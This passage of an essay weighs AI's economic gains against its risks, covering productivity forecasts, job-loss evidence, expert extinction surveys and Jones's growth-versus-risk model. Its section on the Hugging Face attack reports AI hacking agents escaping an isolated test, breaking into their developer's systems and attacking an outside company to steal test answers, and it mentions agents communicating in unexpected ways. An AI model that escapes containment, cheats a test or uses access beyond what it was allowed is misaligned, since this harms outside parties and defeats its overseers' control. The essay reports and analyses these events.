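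Other estimates are far higher. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI would raise world output by 7 percent over ten years and add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. In the same year, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu judged it plausible that AI could make the economy grow by roughly 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate, if it can replace human labour in general. They warned against high confidence in this conclusion.

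The table shows how much Acemoglu's result changes under different assumptions. The alternative values are illustrative, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own values | 0.66% |
| Companies use AI for all the work it can affect | 2.9% |
| AI can affect 50% of work instead of 20% | 7.2% |
| AI saves 54% of labour costs instead of 27% | 14.3% |

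Most of the difference between the low and middle estimates therefore comes from how much work AI can do and how quickly companies adopt it. No plausible values in this formula produce growth of 30 percent a year, because it treats AI as a one-time saving on work that people already do. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for such growth requires companies to copy AI workers as easily as software and to invest what these workers earn in making more of them. The objection is that the tasks AI still could not do would hold back everything else, as slow laboratory work might hold back Amodei's compressed century. Whether growth could be that fast also matters for safety, since some models of existential risk take economic growth as an input.

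Acemoglu's estimate of the gains from AI now looks too low. He based his cost savings on early trials of chatbots and deliberately left out any effect on scientific discovery, and his assumptions imply that AI changes less than 5 percent of work in ten years. That share is hard to believe now that models can do a day's programming, although companies may still take years to reorganise around them. The estimates of explosive growth depend on systems that nobody has built, so a decision about pace should treat them in the same way as the forecasts of cures.

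The official statistics are compatible with a wide range of views. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the annual average of about 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average since the 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for the latest quarter alone, but it is an annualised rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9 percent in those three months, which would amount to 3.6 percent if it continued for a year. The bureau did not say what caused the increase. Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in such data, though an extra 1.5 points a year should eventually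 be obvious.

### Evidence on jobs

Layoff announcements are the most quoted evidence of harm to workers and among the weakest. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 692,510 cuts for January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. More than half of that fall comes from the government, which had made exceptional cuts in 2025. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 of the cuts, or 21 percent, to AI, up 160 percent from a year earlier.

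Cuts blamed on AI therefore rose steeply while cuts overall fell. But Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records the reasons employers give and does not independently verify them. A chief executive may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The count also leaves out people companies never hire.

Payroll records are better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19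 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100).

The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It appears mainly in occupations where AI takes over tasks, and employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

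The 19 percent gap includes growth in the comparison group, so it does not mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of these jobs. The gap narrows when the economists account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. High interest rates, which discourage hiring, are another possible cause, but the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later, long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. AI probably caused part of the gap, because interest rates do not easily explain why it depends on how people use AI, but nobody has established how much.

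*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate that warrants even more caution, which is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Extending an old trend is a crude way to estimate what would have happened without AI, and the researchers who made the estimate acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

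Other researchers see little disruption. In an account published by Brookings, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Its later analysis found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. These findings can be consistent with the payroll data. If young people in exposed occupations made up 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them would amount to about 0.6 percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national figures even though it would be very hard on the people affected.

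Call centres are a good place to look for job losses because support agents were among the first workers to get AI assistants. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found employment worldwide 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising year on year in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that the firm studied, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT was released. It has since stalled or shrunk, while other office work has kept growing.

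The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, appears to contradict this. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* puts the sector there at 2 million workers in 2025, nearly double the number in 2016. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the growth does not show that AI creates call centre jobs. AI could also move work between countries while reducing the total number of jobs. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI removes language barriers. If a job moves from an American agent to a Filipino one, a count of American layoffs would include only the loss.

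### Lost wages as transfers and as costs

When a worker loses a wage, somebody else often keeps the money. Economists call this a transfer because it changes who has the money without making society as a whole poorer. Society becomes poorer when something useful is no longer produced, or when people have to use up time and materials they could have used for something else.

Suppose a call centre agent earns $20,000 a year, and her employer replaces her with software that does the same work for $5,000 of computing and electricity. The employer saves $15,000, which it may keep as profit or pass on to customers. Society's gain depends on what happens to her. The table is based on the assumption that a worker's pay equals the value of what she produces, and it leaves out any value she gets from time at home.

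| What happens to the agent | Employer and customers | Agent | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds an equally good job at once | +$15,000 | $0 | +$15,000 |
| She is out of work for six months, then earns $16,000 a year (first year) | +$15,000 | −$12,000 | +$3,000 |
| The same, each later year | +$15,000 | −$4,000 | +$11,000 |
| She never works again (each year) | +$15,000 | −$20,000 | −$5,000 |

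In the last row the employer profits but society is poorer, because callers get the same service, the software uses $5,000 of resources, and the agent produces nothing. Of the $20,000 she loses, $15,000 is a transfer and $5,000 is a net loss. If she had kept her job but accepted a $3,000 pay cut because her employer threatened to replace her, the whole loss would be a transfer. Unemployment benefits are also transfers, since they move part of her loss to taxpayers without reducing the total.

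One common error is to subtract all lost wages from AI's benefits, which treats money transferred from workers to others as a loss to society. Another is to count the employer's savings as a gain for society while ignoring the worker's loss. Either error can change whether the same event is judged a net gain or a net loss.

In the table's later years, the employer and its customers could pay the agent the missing $4,000 a year and still be $11,000 better off, but no one makes them do so. Money also matters more to someone who has little. A loss of $12,000 may force her out of her flat, while the same sum divided among thousands of customers is too small for any of them to notice. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of the call centre workers who changed jobs in the middle-income countries moved to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer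 service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The losses of young people are harder to see, because a graduate whom nobody hires has no wage to lose. These losses can also reduce total output, rather than only transfer income to others. A junior accountant learns by doing the routine work that AI now does, and if firms stop training juniors, they may be short of experienced accountants in ten years. That shortage would reduce output, unless AI could by then do the senior work as well.

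Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, he would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. The table offers some support for this, because cash can return the $15,000 to the agent, but only useful work can make up for what she no longer produces. The new jobs would have to be worth doing, though, or they would use up resources to hide the loss.

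Slower AI development would delay both the employer's saving and the agent's loss. It would reduce the loss only if people used the extra time, for example if older agents retired and students trained for other occupations. If the main worry is who gets the money, a government can tax those who gain and pay those who lose at any pace of development. The case for slowing down on workers' behalf depends on how long people go without useful work, and that time is likely to be longer when many lose their jobs at once.

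## Putting figures on the risks

Payroll records give at least a rough idea of how AI has affected young workers. There are no such records for the dangers that led Amodei and others to call for a slowdown, because an AI-made pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI has not yet happened. Estimates of these dangers rest on indirect evidence, some of it much better than the rest.

### From recorded harm to expert opinion

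Recorded harms, such as Waymo's injury crashes, are the firmest evidence of AI's risks. AI's role in crime is harder to establish. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This total includes crimes that involved no AI, so it is only an upper limit on the reported losses from crimes that did.

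Near misses are events that could easily have done far more damage than they did. Aviation regulators study near collisions because these are much more common than crashes. The best-known recent case in AI is the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which did some harm but worries people mainly because of what a similar failure might do.

Researchers also model how people could misuse AI. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a RAND scenario in which people use AI to help create new pathogens and release them in several places. That scenario is hypothetical, but Anthropic said in September that it had blocked an actual request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines, so the request may not have been an attempt at misuse.

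Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade is an opinion about an event that has never happened. Such opinions are the weakest evidence, but that does not mean the risk is small.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which work through many steps without a person directing each one, in an environment cut off from the internet. According to its technical report, OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got past the controls that isolated them, broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they were trying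 to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own.

Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. According to OpenAI, agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another in May, and in early July agents caused an outage in an internal system.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agents had "not gone rogue". In his view, OpenAI gave the system a task and it cheated. This is only partly reassuring, because misalignment does not require malice. An agent that attacks an outside company to get a better test score is pursuing its task in a way its developers did not intend.

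The incident shows that AI agents can escape from a test and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to. Some of the steps that Daniel Castro listed as necessary for extinction, such as acting against people's interests and gaining access to resources, have therefore happened on a small scale. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems.

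But the incident cannot be used to estimate how often agents behave like this, because there is no public count of comparable tests. The same three intrusions would be a rate of 1 percent in 300 tests and one in a million in 3 million. The conditions were also unusual, since OpenAI had asked the agents to practise hacking with safeguards off. The company says the safeguards it uses in its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Both companies noticed something was wrong, so the incident is not evidence that agents could keep control of systems against determined opposition.

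How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on how surprising it was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that humanity will permanently lose control of AI. If she considers such an incident three times as likely in a world heading for that outcome as in one that is not, her odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If she thinks hacking agents without safeguards would cheat in either world, her estimate should stay at 5 percent. People who agree on every fact about the attack can therefore draw different conclusions from it.

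### What AI researchers told a large survey

The most quoted figures for extinction come from an October 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The survey put three versions of a question about extinction to separate random groups of respondents.

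| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

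News stories often reported the result as a 5 percent chance of extinction, but the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. The answers don't show how much of the 5 percent is for extinction alone. Almost all the participants also answered a more general question about AI's long-run effects. Their median estimate of the probability of "extremely bad" effects, with extinction as the example, was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent.

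The answers to the two questions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine.

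Only 15 percent of the people invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. On the extreme assumption that every researcher who declined would have answered below 10 percent, the 47 percent in the first row would shrink to about 7 percent of everyone invited. In the version published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that only about 10 percent of participants had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Advocates therefore probably did not dominate the survey.

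A self-selected audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave very different answers. Its median answer to a similar question was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The survey is also old. Its participants gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years. AI needed only about three, as the proofs of 2026 show. This error concerns the speed of progress rather than its danger, but researchers who expected decades of warning might now estimate the risk as higher.

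### Newer forecasts and personal estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts more precise questions to a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

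A government cannot assume that a pause would lower the risk from 10 percent to 2. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Models that can finish a day's programming on their own arguably already exceed the slow scenario, and a delay of a year or two would not make that scenario possible again.

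The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and even odds that it would come by 2035 if it came at all. Together these imply a roughly 31 percent chance by 2035. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was higher, at 70 percent by 2050. Such forecasts are useful because people will be able to check them while decisions about AI are still being made.

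The table lists the main estimates for much larger disasters. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
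| Expert panel, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| AI Futures Project | Catastrophe if takeoff goes at full speed | None | 75% |

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he also reassured readers the company was "trying its best". Other insiders use words instead of numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader may take "meaningful" to mean 2 percent and another 30 percent, so nobody can put the phrase into a calculation.

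The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a 75 percent chance of doom in a full-speed takeoff, where AI improves itself as fast as it can and nobody slows it down. The overall risk also depends on how likely such a takeoff is and on the risk without one. If, for example, a full-speed takeoff has a 40 percent chance and the risk without one is 5 percent, the overall risk is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 5 = 33 percent. Quoting 75 percent as the overall risk would then overstate it by more than a factor of two.

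Other recent surveys measure attitudes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop frontier development. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions and samples. A wish to slow down also doesn't show how large someone thinks the risk is, since a cautious person might want to slow down at a 1 percent risk and a bold person only at 30 percent.

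### The sceptical case

Some specialists think the risks behind these numbers are fictional. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI council on frontier risks, told the Associated Press, in the article on ABC News, that the arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit. Companies do have a motive to make such arguments, but they also profit from promising cures, and a motive doesn't make either claim false. A better reason for doubt is that the people warning of extinction find it hard to describe how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, admits it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

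In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer explains how he and two RAND colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for a scenario that would disprove it, considering only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people live too far apart for the explosions to reach all of them, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. Vermeer and his colleagues worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But they thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone. After also examining climate change, they concluded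 that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible.

This is a good reason to lower estimates of extinction risk that rest on a vague idea of AI launching missiles. It matters much less for estimates of catastrophic risk, because a plague with 800,000 survivors would have killed more than 8 billion people. It also leaves out permanent loss of control, in which AI need not kill anyone. People who fear superintelligence would add that it might invent a way to cause extinction that nobody has thought of. They may be right, but that possibility is not evidence, and they should state how much of their estimate depends on it.

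### Why estimates differ by factors of a hundred

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different events and periods. Extinction is a much narrower event than disempowerment, and a decade is much shorter than the rest of the century. Adjusting for time can also widen a gap. Hubinger's 10 percent is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but his estimate covers 10 years and theirs covers the 78 years to 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, his estimate would be about 1 percent a year and theirs about 0.005 percent, making his more than 200 times as high. The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant, however, because AI is changing so quickly.

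Estimates of extinction risk also differ because disagreements about individual probabilities grow when those probabilities are multiplied. Castro argues that extinction requires a series of conditions. Suppose there are five, and a sceptic gives each a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have been met. The sceptic's estimate of extinction is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. A worried researcher who gives each condition 65 percent gets 11.6 percent, more than a hundred times as much, although the two differ by less than a factor of three on any one condition. The sceptic can also underestimate the risk by treating the conditions as unrelated. An AI able to escape detection would probably also be good at overcoming the remaining barriers, so the later chances should be higher than they would be for an average AI.

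Estimates of small probabilities are also easy to influence. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. Those who first saw examples of other unlikely events gave much lower figures. Experts are probably more consistent, but they too have little experience telling a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk.

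Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that forecasters of advanced AI have no resolved forecasts of its arrival to learn from. They add that people with similar training, working from the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about risk, and some never agree. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The same paper found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Better information might therefore change some minds, but a lack of it cannot explain the dispute between Yampolskiy and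 LeCun, who have both argued about the subject for years.

### Averages and ranges

Averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is often close. But if they have all read the same wrong figure on a sign, the average will be wrong too. AI researchers read the same papers and none of them has seen a superintelligence, so averaging their answers shows what the profession believes, but not whether the belief is accurate.

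The choice of average matters as well. Suppose five experts answer 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent. The median is 5 percent, but the one very high answer pulls the mean up to 16.2 percent, much as in the 2023 survey. The median shows what a typical expert thinks. The mean is the right figure for an expected value if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right. Someone who believes the fifth expert is confused should give that answer less weight and say why, rather than switch to the median to get a smaller number.

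A single average also hides how much the decision depends on the disagreement, so it is better to do the whole calculation with a low, a middle and a high figure. Suppose a rule would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth, but would cause 20 million deaths by delaying cures. The table counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today and treats the answers about disempowerment as if they were about extinction.

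| Risk without the rule | Expected deaths prevented | Compared with 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (close to the superforecasters' median) | 3.2 million | The rule costs more lives |
| 5% (the AI researchers' median) | 40 million | The rule saves more lives |
| 16% (the AI researchers' mean) | 128 million | The rule saves more lives |

The result changes at a risk of 2.5 percent. Two people who put the risk at 5 and 16 percent therefore agree about the rule and don't need to settle which estimate is right. Someone who puts it at 0.4 percent disagrees with both about the rule.

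Other inputs are uncertain too. If the rule might reduce the risk by anything from a fiftieth to a fifth, the expected deaths prevented range from 640,000 to 256 million. These extremes assume that all the inputs are at their lowest or all at their highest, which is unlikely if the inputs are unrelated. A computer can instead draw a random value for each input thousands of times and count how often the rule does more good than harm, though the result is only as reliable as the ranges people choose.

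### The same standard for benefits and risks

Opponents of restrictions, including Castro, often complain that measured benefits are weighed against speculative risks. Sorting the benefits and risks by the strength of their evidence shows where this complaint is fair.

| Evidence | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded events | Extra cancers found in the MASAI trial | Break-ins by AI agents |
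| Early signs | Rentosertib's small phase 2a trial | What the Hugging Face attack suggests about loss of control |
| Models | RAND's estimate of lives lost by waiting for better self-driving cars | RAND's pathogen scenario |
| Opinion about the future | Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases | Hubinger's estimate of extinction |

The complaint holds when someone compares mammography with extinction. Swedish researchers counted the cancers, and nobody can count extinctions. But few decisions involve both.

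Cures from superintelligence are forecasts, just as the risks are. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel about both. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists the gains forecast from rapid progress, including a 10-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot yet eradicate. Anyone who quotes those ten years as a reason for speed should also quote the panel's 10 percent chance of catastrophe, because the same panel produced both figures using the same kind of judgement.

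People should therefore apply the same standard of evidence to forecasts of AI's risks and benefits, whether they are accepting or dismissing them. Someone who accepts expert opinion about the dangers should also accept it about the benefits, and someone who sees the Hugging Face attack as a sign of worse to come should take rentosertib's early results just as seriously as a sign of better drugs.

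Forecasts of AI's benefits and risks can be held to the same standard without requiring the same proof, since doctors can test a cure in a trial but nobody can test extinction that way. Both sides can list the steps their forecast depends on and say which of them someone has already observed. Readers can ask Amodei how many major discoveries AI has made, and Hubinger how often agents escape control when their safeguards are on.

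## Putting benefits and risks on one scale

Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both expect AI to make everyone four times as rich, but also think there is a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone. They still have to decide how much wealth would make up for that risk, and to do so they need a unit that measures both.

### Lives, years and money

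The simplest unit is a life. A 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as disease, old age and accidents cause in 15 months. But counting lives treats a death at 90 and a death at 9 as equal losses, and leaves out illness and poverty.

Counting years of life gives more weight to the young. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumes, a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 3.2 billion years. If people who die of ordinary causes each lose 15 years, their deaths cause a loss of about 0.9 billion years annually. The same risk then equals three and a half years of ordinary deaths, instead of the 15 months found by counting deaths. If superintelligence could give an 85-year-old centuries more, each ordinary death would mean a much greater loss, and the figure would fall again.

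A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) also takes health into account. Ten years with a painful disease that reduces the quality of life to 0.7 count as seven QALYs, so a drug that removes the pain adds three even if it doesn't prolong life. Critics object that this method gives less credit for prolonging a disabled person's life than a healthy person's. It also misses one of the main dangers of AI. If people permanently lost control of their future but stayed alive and healthy, a count of lives or QALYs might show no harm.

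Wages, cheaper goods and health can all be measured in money. To value lives this way, governments use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate largely from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies in which American workers earned about $61 a year more for an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of a fatal accident. A hundred thousand such workers would together receive $6.1 million for a risk expected to kill one of them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the 2025 value, the 45 lives a year that AI-assisted breast screening would save in the middle estimate are worth about $640 million.

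The drawback of using money as the scale is that it gives richer people more weight. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes a hypothetical ballot on which every household writes the most it would pay for a safety programme, and the answers are added up. A rich household can write a larger sum than a poor one that faces the same danger. Governments reduce this problem by using one average value for everyone in the country.

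Some decision-makers prefer not to convert lives into money. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop doing so for two air pollutants because it considered its earlier valuations too uncertain. The agency told Newsday that it still considers and values the effects on health. Similarly, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares ways of pacing AI but reports risk and lost services separately. In one of its scenarios, a policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Reporting the two separately is more honest than hiding a doubtful valuation in a precise total. But anyone who accepts or rejects that policy has still judged whether the added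 safety is worth the lost services, and readers can check that judgement more easily if it is expressed as a number.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He gave his answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

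In Jones's first model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once and that, if people survive, they keep the new standard of living forever. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

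Jones also needs a value for a year of life. A common American figure is $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. He puts consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The value of a life and consumption have both risen since, but the ratio has hardly changed. For 2023, the Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million, spread over the same 40 years, is 5.9 times annual consumption of $56,000 per person.

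One more year of AI therefore raises people's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of death. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so society should start using AI. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the loss is then also 10 percent. In symbols, they stop when v = g/δ, where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption and δ is the yearly risk.

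How long that takes depends on how quickly money loses its value to people who already have plenty. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value v then rises by 0.1 with each year of 10 percent growth, so it takes 40 years to go from 6 to 10. The general formula is

T = 1/δ − v₀/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 100 − 60 = 40 years,

where v₀ is today's value of 6. People end up consuming about 55 times as much as today (e⁴), and the chance that everyone has died is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁴, or 33 percent.

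Jones also tries utility that levels off faster, with a curvature of 2 instead of the logarithm's 1, so each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. If c is consumption and today's level is 1, well-being is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1. So v is 6 today and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. At 10 percent growth this takes ln(1.57)/0.10 = 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4 percent. Both results agree with those in Jones's paper.

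The only difference between 40 years and 4.5 is the assumed value of getting richer.

| Consumption per person | Well-being with logarithmic utility | Well-being with curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Four times as much | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

With a curvature of 2, infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, and the first doubling of wealth brings half of that gain. People therefore soon have little to gain from more growth, though they still have just as much to lose. In slides from 2025, Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are simply less afraid of risk than other people.

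Economists use both assumptions, but logarithmic utility has no upper limit, which implies that a society offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to prefer a higher curvature, though it doesn't establish that 2 is the right number.

The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 percent of consumption against a gain of 10, and society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. The smaller gain that Goldman Sachs forecasts, an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year, would justify starting only if the yearly risk were below 1.5/6, or 0.25 percent, assuming all of that growth went into consumption.

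### How longer lives reverse the result

Jones's second model includes extra years of life, which don't lose their value the way extra televisions do. In this model, AI brings a single chance of extinction at the start instead of a danger every year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and the death rate may also fall by half.

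With a curvature of 2 and Jones's other assumptions, the total well-being from a future is 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g), where m is the yearly death rate, g is the yearly growth rate, and the added 0.01 discounts the future after allowing for births. Without AI the total is 325. The largest acceptable risk brings the expected total with AI down to 325. The table applies the formula to Jones's cases and to two others, in which growth stays at 2 percent or AI ends all cancer deaths, about a sixth of the world's total.

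| What AI brings if it doesn't kill everyone | Total well-being | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10 percent growth and no cancer deaths | 373 | 13% |
| Half the death rate, ordinary growth | 438 | 26% |
| Half the death rate, 10 percent growth | 458 | 29% |

Halving the death rate would justify accepting far more extinction risk than infinite riches would. According to Jones, this is because lower mortality and extinction are measured in the same units. A person who might die of cancer or of AI cares about the total chance of dying.

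The dispute over cures therefore matters more to this calculation than the one over economic growth. The AI researchers' median estimate of the danger, 5 percent, is just above the risk that growth alone would justify and far below the risk that growth and a halved death rate would justify together. Someone who believes that estimate should accept the gamble if Amodei is right about cures, but refuse it if Javorsky is right that superintelligence would do little for patients.

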